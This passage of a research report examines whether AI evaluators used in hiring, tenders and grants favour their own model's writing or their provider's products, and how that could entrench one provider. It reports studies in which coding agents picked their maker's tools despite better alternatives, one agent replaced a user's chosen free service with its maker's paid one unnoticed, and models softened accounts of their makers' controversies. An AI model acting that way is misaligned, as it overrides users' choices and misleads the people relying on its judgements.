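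Pagan and colleagues tested newer models and many more pairings. They chose ten job advertisements, from primary school teacher to chief financial officer, and found 50 CVs for each, half of them a close match for the job and half a moderate match. Eleven models each wrote a cover letter of about 350 to 400 words for every candidate, for a total of 5,500 letters. Nine of these models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek and ran on company servers. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, were small enough to run on an applicant's laptop.

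The nine server-based models also scored every candidate from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, on the letter alone and on both together. They repeated each evaluation four times, for a total of 414,000 evaluations. Every letter carried the same gender-neutral name. The models scored the letters one at a time, which is closer to ordinary screening than choosing between two texts.

#### A shared ranking of writers

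The evaluators broadly agreed on which writers were best when they saw only the letters. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 0.44 above, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.53 below. The evaluators' rankings of the eleven writers for the same candidate had an average rank correlation of 0.63.

The differences shrank once the evaluators could also read the CV. The largest average advantage fell from 0.45 to 0.12 points, and the correlation between the evaluators' rankings of writers fell to 0.27. The evaluators still agreed almost perfectly on which candidates were strongest, so they remained reliable, and the CV gave them better evidence than the letter. Among the writers, GPT-4o-mini dropped from second place to slightly below average, and GPT-5-mini rose from below average to first.

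Self-preference was more noticeable when the CV was included, but it was still small. A model's score for its own letters partly reflects approval that other evaluators share, so only the amount above the average evaluator's score for those letters can count as a special advantage. The table shows this difference for the three models with the strongest self-preference.

| Writer model | Average advantage across all nine evaluators | Advantage with its own model as evaluator | Extra from its own model |
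|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Approval that the evaluators share makes up more than half of the advantage for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and a little under half for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no preference for its own letters. Close matches for the job scored 2.12 points higher on average than moderate matches, which is about 18 times the largest extra in the table.

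#### How many strong candidates lose out?

A small advantage can still decide who makes a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues ranked each group of 50 candidates by CV alone. They then gave the top 25 letters written by one model and the other 25 letters written by another, and counted how many of the weaker candidates moved into the top 25 once the letters were included.

Some strong candidates are displaced even if everyone uses the same AI writer, because letters add information and scores vary a little. This baseline averaged 8.2 percent, or about two of the 25 strong candidates. In the worst pairing, the strong candidates used Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. That displaced a further 7.3 percent, or 1.8 strong candidates, on average across the nine evaluators. The highest figure for any single evaluator and pairing was 3.2 candidates.

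These results are upper limits for this set of models more than typical results, because in a real pool the strong candidates would not all choose the model that writes worst while the weaker ones all chose a good one. However, the experiment included no letters written without AI, and Pagan and colleagues expect applicants who don't use AI to lose more.

### Whose customers gain?

DeepSeek V3.2 was the most biased evaluator in the combined test, measured by how consistently it ranked some writers above others. It most favoured OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and it placed DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model from its own maker, near the bottom. If DeepSeek V3.2 were the dominant evaluator, its bias would give applicants a reason to become OpenAI's customers.

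Pagan and colleagues traced most of the pattern to measurable features of the letters. When the nine evaluators saw only the letter, they all rewarded similarity to the wording of the job advertisement, nearly three times as strongly as readability, the next strongest feature. GPT-4o-mini's letters were closer to the advertisement's wording than any other writer's, which explains much of their high standing. As an evaluator, however, GPT-4o-mini rewarded this similarity less than any of the others did, so applicants who used it to write their letters would have gained more from almost any competitor's evaluator.

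A letter that addresses the advertisement closely may well be a better letter, in which case the reward is partly deserved. But the writers reused more of the advertisement's wording when the candidate's CV was a weaker match, so an evaluator that rewards this can give extra credit to letters that cover up a poor fit. Measurable features such as this one explained the scores almost exactly as well as the writer's identity did. In this experiment, evaluators recognising a model by some hidden signature could therefore explain little more, which makes shared style a more likely explanation than self-recognition.

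These findings weaken the connection between the second link and the third. Applicants have reason to move to whichever model the evaluators favour most, but that model can belong to a competitor of the dominant evaluator's provider. Applicants would also find it hard to choose the right model, since both the best writer and the bias of each evaluator in Pagan and colleagues' test depended on whether the evaluator saw the CV. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most neutral evaluator when it saw the CV, but the most biased when it read only the letter, partly because it favoured its own letters and those of the related model Gemini 3 Flash.

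A provider's customers could still gain something extra in particular cases. The earlier example of how a network effect might start used a figure of two points out of a hundred. The 0.12 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash is a little more than half of that, the figure for GPT-5-mini is about a third, and the figure for Gemini 3.5 Flash is a tenth.

### Do small models pay the penalty?

The two laptop models ranked lowest. With the CV present, and excluding evaluations where a model judged its own letters, Llama-3.1-8B won 36 percent of its comparisons with other writers and DeepSeek-R1-8B won 42 percent, compared with 47 percent for the weakest server-based model. Pagan and colleagues present this as a disadvantage for people who can't pay for access to a better model.

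The penalty probably reflects the models' size, or something that comes with it, rather than where they run. An evaluator reads only the letter and cannot tell whether the model that wrote it ran on a laptop or in a data centre. Both local models had about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a large commercial model, and Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that size and hosting are "confounded by design". Open weights do not seem to be the cause either, because DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Flash have open weights and both did well. DeepSeek-R1-8B's letters averaged 288 words, short of the 350 to 400 requested, so its low score may partly be a fair judgement of poorer work. Separating size from hosting would require testing models of the same size both locally and in a data centre.

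The gate tax depends on how much an applicant must pay to escape this penalty. Someone without a subscription can use a provider's free chatbot instead of running a small model at home. If the free version writes about as well as GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5-mini, the tax in money could be close to zero for many applicants. It would be higher for those who cannot send their documents to an outside company, such as a defence contractor with confidential designs.

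### Would the same happen with bids and proposals?

None of these experiments followed real applicants to a job offer. Pagan and colleagues used real CVs and advertisements but matched them by computer. None of the candidates had applied for the job, and no human recruiter assessed them. Even the close matches averaged only 4.83 out of 10 when scored on both CV and letter, which the scoring guide describes as relevant background without enough specific experience. The results may not hold for excellent candidates, because a letter could have less effect on their scores when their CVs are already strong.

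None of the experiments tested contract bids or grant proposals. The closest is Laurito and colleagues' test of choices between papers, where an evaluator picks a piece of research based on a short text, but that is also where they were least sure of bias. Bids and proposals differ from cover letters in how much evidence the evaluator has besides the prose. A city can compare the sensor company's price, certificates and past contracts with those of other bidders, much as Pagan and colleagues' evaluators could consult the CV. A grant proposal often includes less of this evidence. Thelwall and colleagues tested Gemma on British proposals using only the sections on vision and approach, which is closer to reading the cover letter alone. In Pagan and colleagues' experiment, the largest advantage for a writer model was nearly four times as big when evaluators had only the cover letter. However,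 a long proposal also contains far more substance than a one-page letter, which could reduce the influence of style.

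## Does an AI evaluator favour the company that made it?

An evaluator can favour its provider even if it doesn't prefer its own prose. In the earlier example of the two leak-detection products, provider favouritism would reward a company for building on provider A's model rather than for writing with it. Like self-preference, this would give the company an advantage unrelated to merit, so it belongs to the second link.

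Researchers have found favouritism mainly when a model chooses or recommends AI products. When a model scores work that carries a company's name, which is closer to what an evaluator does, the average effect is usually small and sometimes disadvantages the provider.

### Where favouritism could come from

A model's training text may contain so much praise of its provider's products that the model associates the provider's name with quality. The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's request, often states which model is answering, and the model may then favour anything connected with that name. The provider may also tune the model deliberately to serve the company's interests.

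Researchers can separate the effect of training associations from that of a stated identity by changing only the system prompt. A preference that depends on the stated identity should disappear when the prompt omits that identity, and should move to a competitor when the prompt names the competitor. A preference from training should remain after both changes. Researchers also need to run the same test on other companies' models, because all of them may favour a famous company. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) found that three commercial models always recommended well-known skincare brands when all the products had the same specifications, although none of the models' makers sells skincare.

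A provider can deliberately use either training or the system prompt to make a model favour it, so the resulting favouritism may look accidental. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) offers three explanations for the favouritism it found in AI models: developers intended it, it was a side effect of their other choices, or it emerged as a form of misalignment. An evaluator's scores cannot show which explanation is right. That would take evidence from inside the provider, such as its tuning examples, internal instructions or copies of the model from before and after tuning.

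### Changing the model's stated identity

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight models, with about 41,000 queries. In the basic word-association test, a model received sixteen words, half good (love, success) and half bad (war, failure), and had to write one of two model names after each. On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 matched good words with their own name and bad words with the competitor's 87 to 98 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from a model with no preference.

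When the researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o through the API, the interface that software developers use, the preference disappeared, with scores of 51 and 53 percent. The website's system prompt identifies the model as ChatGPT, but the API adds no such sentence. Without it, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not identify themselves reliably. When asked which version of Claude they were, both answered Claude 2.0.

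Lehr and colleagues then added the missing statement of identity to the prompt. With a prompt saying that it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o again favoured its own name, 91 to 94 percent of the time. With a prompt saying that it was Gemini or Claude, it assigned almost every positive word to that competitor. Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly behaved the same way, although a prompt saying that it was ChatGPT removed its preference for Gemini over GPT without reversing it. The effect even appeared with Kingo, a model the researchers had invented, which could have no reputation in the training data. A prompt saying "You are not ChatGPT" did not have the same effect, so mentioning the name alone does not explain it.

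Training also affected which chief executive the models favoured. Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured Google's Sundar Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman about 95 percent of the time, whichever identity the prompt gave it. GPT-4o also leaned towards Pichai, even when the prompt correctly identified it as ChatGPT.

#### From word associations to decisions

A strong word association may not affect a decision, so the researchers also asked the models for ratings in three business scenarios. An executive was hiring a marketing manager who had praised one model and dismissed another. A software firm was assessing a security product that ran on one of the two models. A hospital was considering a medical chatbot. The table shows each model's rating of the option connected with its own name, on a seven-point scale, minus its rating of the option connected with its competitor's name. A negative number means the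 model rated the competitor's option higher.

| Evaluator and competitor | Option | Prompt gives true identity | Prompt gives competitor's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | Job candidate | 0.18 | −0.07 |
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | Security software | 0.12 | −0.28 |
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | Medical chatbot | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | Job candidate | 0.06 | −0.18 |
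| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | Security software | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | Medical chatbot | −0.06 | −0.33 |

Lehr and colleagues ran 24 tests, including similar comparisons with Claude, and the models significantly favoured the option matching their stated identity in 20 of them. But half of the 24 tests gave the model a false identity, which an institution would have little reason to do. In the 12 tests with true identities, the models significantly favoured the matching option in 8. GPT-4o's advantage for its own side in those 12 tests averaged 0.17 points, and Gemini's averaged zero.

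These results suggest that the risk depends on how an institution obtains its evaluator. A city that uses a model through the API and tells it to score bids may never trigger the effect, but it might if it buys a finished product whose system prompt opens with the model's name. Telling the model to be neutral may not help, since doing so left Gemini's word associations unchanged. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may identify themselves correctly without a system prompt that names them.

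### Scoring work that carries a company's name

*The Quiet Bundling* is a study of about 3,600 decisions by two coding agents, programs that write and change software for a user. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3. In the part of the study closest to an evaluator's work, the agents reviewed 25 pieces of code of varying quality, which the researchers randomly attributed to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody.

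The study found no meaningful favouritism. Claude Code scored code under the two companies' names about equally. Codex scored code slightly higher under its own name than under Claude's, but both agents scored code labelled as written by a person higher than code under either company's name. Claude Code's result is unlikely to be due to a missing identity cue, because the agent referred to itself as Claude when reasoning about another task in the study.

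A test of newer models suggests the same. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score the writing in four documents by Popov, changing only the filename. "Document_from_Claude", for example, implied that Claude was the author. The models gave 10,944 scores, each out of 10. Compared with filenames naming a competitor, filenames naming the evaluator's own model family raised Gemini's scores by an average of 0.05 points, but lowered GPT's by 0.04 and Claude's by 0.10.

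Those averages combine very different results for individual documents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher under Claude's name than under its competitors' names, and a passage from a book 0.56 points lower. A provider could not rely on an effect that changes direction, but the effect could still keep an individual applicant off a shortlist.

Learned reputations may explain some of these differences. *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, a small study of three open-weight models, used 63 pairs of programs, each with one working and one faulty version, and changed only the claimed author. The evaluator had to decide whether to accept each program or test it first. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was most lenient towards OpenAI names, but Alibaba's Qwen3.6 was strictest with its own family and most lenient towards Anthropic's. Qwen's extra strictness disappeared when the instructions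 were in Polish, whereas loyalty to a provider should not depend on the language of the instructions.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found a consistent effect from labels that marked work as the judge's own or another's, without naming a model. A real bid would name a product or a company.

### Choosing and recommending AI products

The coding agents behaved very differently when they had to choose a product. The idea for *The Quiet Bundling* came from a university class that used Claude Code to build a "council" of models from five companies, and Claude Code made Claude the chair of the discussion.

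In a controlled version, the researchers gave each agent 25 programming tasks that required an AI model. When free to choose, Claude Code picked Anthropic's software kit more than 80 percent of the time, and Codex picked OpenAI's almost every time. The researchers then added invented figures showing that the competitor's kit was faster and better documented. Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic's kit 88 percent of the time.

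In another 30 tasks, the agents had to design evaluation systems for uses such as contract arbitration and patent examination. When they could choose any model as the judge, both agents almost always chose their own. Even when the instructions recommended a competitor, Claude Code chose Claude 92 percent of the time.

Most of Claude Code's preference for Anthropic came from the software around the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran through the API without that wrapper, it chose Anthropic's kit 16 percent of the time instead of 88 percent in the test with the invented figures, and it chose Claude as judge 7 percent of the time instead of 92 percent. The wrapper includes a description that formally only specifies when to use a tool for Anthropic's API, but in at least one case the agent cited it as a reason to choose Anthropic.

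This is weak evidence that an evaluator would score bids unfairly, because the same agents showed no meaningful favouritism as code reviewers. It is more relevant to the first link, because if the city's staff asked a coding agent to build a bid-scoring system, the agent might install its own provider's model as the evaluator, and the staff might never consider another.

#### Loyalty or fame?

Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products for coding, mathematics and other uses, then compared the rankings with the products' results on performance benchmarks. On average, the models ranked their own company's products 0.2 positions too high, equivalent to one extra place in every fifth ranking. OpenAI's models favoured their own company most.

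OpenAI also stands out in the test most like a tender. In *Telling an LLM who made it changes which vendor it recommends*, Pinkowish had four models act as procurement assistants for an imaginary company choosing among Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the Chinese provider Z.ai. There were more than 5,000 runs across all versions of the test, and in the basic version the four proposals were identical except for the vendor's name. Both of OpenAI's models strongly favoured OpenAI even when the prompt didn't say who had made them, which suggests that the preference came from training rather than from being told who made them.

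The order of the proposals also affected the recommendations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the first or last vendor on the list 70 percent of the time, when an even spread would give 50 percent. Pinkowish rotated the proposals to cancel out this effect, but it would remain if a city loaded its bids alphabetically.

OpenAI's fame may explain part of its success. In *The Quiet Bundling*, Claude Opus 4.6 without its wrapper chose OpenAI's kit on most runs, even before the researchers described it as better, although Anthropic, which makes Claude, had nothing to gain from that choice. But fame alone should have led Claude and Gemini to favour OpenAI as strongly in the procurement test as OpenAI's own models did, and Pinkowish singles out OpenAI's models.

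Code written by an earlier generation of models shows how hard it is to tell whether a model favours a company because that company made it or because the company is well known. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to write programs that needed outside services, such as speech recognition or cloud hosting. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred Google in eight of the 15 kinds of task for which Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offer a service, more than any other model did. But Meta's Llama also preferred Google to Amazon, and most of the other models preferred Amazon.

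Commercial ties do not predict the models' other choices well. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI and sells its models, yet those models rarely favoured Microsoft's services. Market share does not explain the pattern either. Microsoft had 23 percent of the cloud market, but only 2 percent of the models' cloud-hosting code used its Azure service. Zhang and colleagues could not identify the cause because they had no access to the training data.

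Sometimes the models replaced a service that the user had already chosen. One of the researchers had asked Gemini to fix a program that used a free speech-recognition tool, and Gemini rewrote it to use Google's paid service. Such replacements occurred in 2 percent of the tests with existing code. In a small trial, 87 percent of participants did not notice them.

#### A company's reputation

Favouritism can also affect what a model reports about its provider. In a pre-registered experiment, with the analysis fixed in advance, Finke and Casper had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI gave more favourable accounts of their own company's controversies than of other companies'. Finke and Casper found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba, although Google's models had promoted Google products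 in the Haverford College audit by Dubash and Friedler.

The effect for xAI was 0.15, on a scale where 1 would mean that a model's answers were entirely favourable about its own company and entirely unfavourable about the others. Scoring a bid is a different task from discussing a news story, but public buyers often consider a supplier's record, and an evaluator that plays down its provider's data breaches or lawsuits could give that record too little weight.

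### When the provider is also a bidder

Favouritism towards A, the evaluator's provider, does not affect most tenders because A has no stake in the result, such as when the city is buying gravel. The risk is greatest when A bids, or when a bidder sells A's model, builds on it or competes with it.

BidNet Direct, a public tender site, lists one such tender, a US state's request for an AI assistant for all its executive-branch employees. A provider may also have a less obvious interest in a bid. As the California Department of Technology's *Tech Alert* explains, state departments can buy AI products through existing cloud contracts, and a cloud company may sell another company's model. Amazon sells Anthropic's Claude, so a bid from Amazon could earn money for Anthropic. According to the newsletter *Procurement's playbook just broke*, OpenAI and Anthropic have also set up consulting businesses,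 so they may compete to install AI as well as to sell models.

An official who owned shares in a bidder would normally have to declare the interest and step aside. The company that trained an AI evaluator has a similar interest if it gains from a bid's success, and it may also control the evaluator's default instructions. This conflict of interest exists even if every score is fair. A losing bidder would also find it hard to show that a score was unfair, because favouritism of the kind Finke and Casper measured becomes visible only across many responses.

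Even if there are few of these contracts, they matter to the claim about a dominant provider because the winner may supply the institution's next evaluator. If A's model helps A win the city's contract for AI services, the same model could score the bids when that contract comes up for renewal. A's advantage in scoring would then help decide which evaluator the institution uses, connecting the second link back to the first. Self-preference that only rewards applicants who write with A would not have this effect. No study has observed such a cycle, and small biases might not sustain one. GPT-4o's average advantage of 0.17 points is about 3 percent of the range of a seven-point scale, which could decide a close tender but would not make a much worse bid win.

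An evaluator that treated competing AI companies equally could still favour the AI industry as a whole in such a tender. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models to estimate salaries. Changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the estimates by about 10 percent, although actual pay differed by only 2.7 percent. If the same tendency affected bids, an evaluator from any provider could give both leak-detection products an unearned advantage over a firm that finds leaks with engineers and listening equipment.

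#### The comparison with search engines

A search engine that lists its own shopping service first has a similar conflict of interest, because it ranks companies it competes with. Finke and Casper make this comparison and cite the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from ranking their own services more favourably. In both cases, the company that controls the ranking can gain from a bias that users may never notice.

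A search company applies its own ranking rules to everyone who uses the service, whereas a city using an AI evaluator writes its own criteria and can overrule the model. This gives the AI provider less control over any single contract. But a bidder usually cannot see how the evaluator scored its competitors, while anyone can run a search and see which service comes first. A searcher can also scroll past the first result, but a bid rejected by a gatekeeping evaluator is eliminated.

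### Is there a documented deliberate case?

No publicly documented case shows a provider deliberately tuning an evaluator to favour its own interests in a real tender, hiring round or grant competition. The closest documented intervention is a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Finke and Casper describe how Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, acknowledged the change, which concerned sources saying that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. This is evidence that a few words in a system prompt can protect a company's owner, but Grok was not evaluating applications for an institution.

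The wrapper around Claude Code is also Anthropic's own work, and it changed which company's products the agent chose. Anthropic may not have intended this effect, since a company has an ordinary reason to include instructions for its own tools. Deliberate favouritism would also conflict with the providers' published rules. Anthropic says in its constitution for Claude that it does not want the model to privilege Anthropic's interests when helping users, and OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. But models from both companies played down their makers' controversies in Finke and Casper's experiment, so a published rule does not prove that an evaluator is neutral.

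## Why might institutions and applicants settle on the same provider?

Institutions could all choose provider A's evaluator because it is the most accurate on sale. Applicants could then choose A's writer model because most institutions use A's evaluator, giving A a large share of both groups. Economic theory gives a reason for institutions to share an evaluator, and for applicants to follow them if the evaluator favours A's text. A self-reinforcing lead also requires institutions to follow applicants, and it is much harder to find a reason for them to do so.

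### Two employers and one algorithm

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan model two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither firm can see that value. Each firm ranks the candidates either with its own recruiters or with an algorithm that one vendor sells to both. The two teams of recruiters make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate than either team, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

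A second firm that shares the first firm's algorithm loses the benefit of an independent ranking. With a shared ranking, it always gets that ranking's second choice. With an independent ranking, if the two rankings agree about the best candidate, that person has already been hired and the second firm takes its own second choice, which is worth the same on average as the shared one. If they disagree, it gets its own first choice, which in most versions of the model is worth more than a second choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a hiring committee with two posts to fill. Once the committee has hired its favourite, it can take the runner-up from the same meeting, or it can meet again the next day and form a new ranking, which is the better option in those versions of the model.

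Suppose the sensor company and a competitor each need an engineer, and the three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. The rankings follow the Mallows model, one of the two kinds that Kleinberg and Raghavan study, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2 for recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm, recruiters rank the best engineer first 57 percent of the time and the algorithm 60 percent. The table shows the average value of the engineer a firm hires, before it knows whether it will hire first or second.

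| The firm uses | Competitor uses recruiters | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its competitor does, so both adopt it. Each then ends up with 6.19, slightly less than the 6.21 it would have had if both had kept their recruiters.

The loss is only about 0.2 percent, and it appears only when the algorithm's factor is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Above that range, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm. Below it, the second firm does better to keep its recruiters once the first has adopted the algorithm. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples are also small. With three candidates and errors that follow a bell curve, the two firms can lose about 4 percent, and with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Larger losses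 are possible if a bad hire can cost a firm more than the person produces. Under other assumptions about errors, sharing makes no difference or helps.

These results support the first link, because firms may converge on one evaluator even when they would do better collectively with independent judgement. But the cause is accuracy, not a network effect. In the engineer example, the algorithm is worth 0.20 to a firm whose competitor uses recruiters but only 0.06 to a firm whose competitor already uses the algorithm. With a network effect, the second figure would be larger than the first. An algorithm with only a small lead in accuracy may not capture the whole market either. In a simulation with five firms that hire in a fixed order, only the first firm uses the algorithm when its accuracy lead is small, while all five use it when the lead is large.

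The model also assumes that the institutions compete for the same winners. Two employers do, and two funders might if they refuse to pay for the same project twice. But the city, the jobs platform and the grant agency in the sensor company's case do not, because a company that wins the city's contract can still win the grant. Such institutions don't lose candidates to one another, so each should buy the most accurate evaluator it can afford.

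Choosing a different provider may not change how candidates are ranked. The nine evaluators that Pagan and colleagues tested ranked the same candidates in nearly the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.92. Each pool mixed close and moderate matches for the job, which made agreement easier, so the correlation would probably be lower for a shortlist of similar candidates. If it were still that high, an employer that chose B's evaluator to avoid a monoculture would get nearly the same rankings as A's customers. Those rankings would also be about as accurate, which weakens the case for everyone choosing A.

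#### How large could the loss be?

Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms acting in their own interest together hire people whose total value is at least half of the best achievable total. This holds for any number of firms and any number of evaluators, shared or private. Equivalently, the price of anarchy (the best achievable total divided by the total that self-interested firms reach) is at most 2.

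The proof starts with the people firms would hire under the best arrangement. When firms act selfishly, earlier firms take some of these people before the intended firm's turn. If the people taken early account for at least half of the best arrangement's total value, the selfish firms together already have at least half of that value. Otherwise, at least half was still available, and firms could have obtained that much by switching to the rankings they would use in the best arrangement. In a stable outcome, no firm gains by switching, so the firms must already be doing at least as well.

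The bound describes the worst case, and the losses in the examples above are far smaller. But a guarantee of only half the achievable value would not reassure a public buyer, and the bound assumes that no hire has a negative value, which rules out the most damaging cases that Kleinberg and Raghavan describe.

Another condition is that the better of two candidates must be at least as likely as the worse one to come out ahead, whatever their irrelevant traits. An evaluator that strongly prefers its own model's writing breaks this condition when only the weaker candidate uses that model. Robert Kleinberg and colleagues cite the documented biases of language models as a reason to relax the condition, and show that the limit rises gradually as they do. If the weaker candidate came out ahead 55 percent of the time in the worst-affected pairs, the limit would rise from 2 to about 2.5. The limit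 applies only to the total value of the people hired, so a market could stay well within it even if every firm rejected the same good candidate.

### Which writer model should an applicant choose?

Suppose a share q of institutions uses provider A's evaluator and the rest use provider B's. Suppose also that writing with a model from the evaluator's provider adds e to an applicant's chance of selection. An applicant who always writes with A's model then gains qe on average, while one who always writes with B's gains (1 − q)e. The advantage of choosing A is the difference, e(2q − 1).

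The table uses an illustrative e of 5 percentage points. Evaluators' measured preference for their own model's text over a competitor's is mostly small and inconsistent.

| Institutions using A's evaluator | Advantage of writing with A |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points |
| 60% | 1 point |
| 75% | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 4 points |
| 100% | 5 points |

In theory, every applicant who must pick one writer model should switch to A as soon as A's evaluator has more than half of the market, but the advantage at that stage is too small to notice. If the sensor company makes 20 bids a year, an advantage of 1 percentage point brings one extra win every five years. The company could not detect even a 4-point advantage from its own results, because it would need about 1,700 applications with each writer model to tell a success rate of 24 percent from one of 20 percent with reasonable confidence. Applicants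 would have to rely on rumour, published tests or the provider's advertising, any of which could also lead them to a model that brings no advantage.

The formula also assumes that each evaluator favours its own provider's text and that the two writer models are otherwise equal. If B wrote better letters and both evaluators gave them 2 extra points for that reason, applicants would do better with B until A's evaluator had 70 percent of the market. Much of the advantage that Pagan and colleagues measured came from this kind of shared preference, so an evaluator's market share could be a poor guide to the best writer model.

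Applicants who know which evaluator each institution uses can multi-home, using both providers to get the bonus at every institution. For someone who already writes with A, adding B is worth (1 − q)e, which is 2 points when A's share is 60 percent and half a point when it is 90 percent. Multi-homing is therefore most useful while the market is divided and much less useful once A is dominant.

#### When every applicant uses A

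An applicant gains from writing with A's model only if some competing applicants don't use it. Suppose all institutions use A's evaluator and 100 equally good applicants compete for 20 places. Their average chance of getting a place is 20 percent whichever models they write with, because the number of places is fixed.

| Applicants writing with A | Chance with A | Chance without A |
|---|---|---|
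| Almost none | 25% | 20% |
| Half | 22.5% | 17.5% |
| Almost all | 20% | 15% |

Once all 100 applicants write with A, each has the same chance of winning as before anyone used it, but anyone who stops risks falling behind. If each pays $10 a month, together they spend $12,000 a year without changing who wins. Freelancer.com, a large online marketplace for short digital jobs, includes an AI writing tool in memberships that start at that price, as Galdin and Silbert note in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025).

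Some applicants who pay the gate tax may still be better off, because a writer model also saves them time. A company that used to spend two days on a bid might gladly pay $10 to finish it in one. But any good writer model would save about as much time, so this benefit gives the company no reason to prefer A's.

### What happens when most applicants write with AI?

Applicants seem to be adopting AI writing in general, but there is no good evidence that they are converging on one provider's model. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) used a classifier to estimate that AI had generated about 20 percent of the abstracts of Japanese research projects funded in the 2026 financial year. The share was about 25 percent in fields related to informatics and 10 percent in the mathematical and physical sciences. The paper also cites an American study,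 which estimated that AI had modified 8 to 20 percent of sentences in grant texts by 2025. Neither estimate is broken down by which model wrote the text.

#### Freelance jobs

Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com and the 2.7 million applications for them between January 2021 and July 2024. The jobs had budgets of $30 to $250, and freelancers applied with a price and a short written proposal. In a Tuck School of Business article, *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin explains that an employer may receive around 60 applications within minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable.

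The researchers used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18 on how well it fitted the job advertisement. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26. In the later period, the equivalent price cut was about $15. Both figures cover only the applications that employers probably looked at.

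Before ChatGPT, employers had good reason to value tailored proposals. Freelancers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals and were also more likely to do the job well. Each extra point on the tailoring scale went with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance that the job would end with a five-star rating. After ChatGPT, the tailoring score no longer predicted the rating. Time spent on the application still did, but employers could not see it and could no longer infer it from the text. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored.

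Individual freelancers still had a reason to use the tool. After adjustment for price, reputation, country and tailoring, its proposals had about 27 percent higher odds of winning. But only paying members could use it, and they may have differed from other freelancers in ways the adjustment missed.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Pagan and colleagues cite the 19 percent as direct evidence from the platform, but it comes from the simulation, which removes all information from the proposals. Real employers still gave them some weight. The simulation also predicts a 5 percent fall in average wages. The average winning bid did fall from $113 to $108, but the number of applications per job more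 than doubled, from 29 to 63, over the same period, and more of them came from newcomers.

Employers in the simulation are better off by less than 1 percent, because lower wages make up for weaker hires. If that is right, employers may have little reason to fix the process, even though the best freelancers lose work.

#### CVs and fellowships

In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, Pappalardo (2026) simulated the same problem with CVs. Three open-weight models rewrote real CVs to match real job advertisements in eight occupations. The original CVs and the advertisements all predated ChatGPT. A similarity score between CV and advertisement stood in for automated screening. The rewritten CVs matched the advertisements better and became more alike. After a single rewrite, other candidates replaced more than half of the top five in a pool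 of 20.

Some of that change came from invented content. Between 37 and 74 percent of the rewritten sentences were not supported by the original CVs. Replacing or removing the unsupported content removed nearly all of the improvement in match, but more than a third of the original top five still dropped out. An employer that checked every claim would therefore still get a different shortlist. The study does not show that the original shortlist was better, since a similarity score is a crude measure of ability. A language model would also assess a CV differently from a similarity score, although the evaluators in Pagan and colleagues' experiment strongly rewarded similarity to the advertisement when they saw only the letter.

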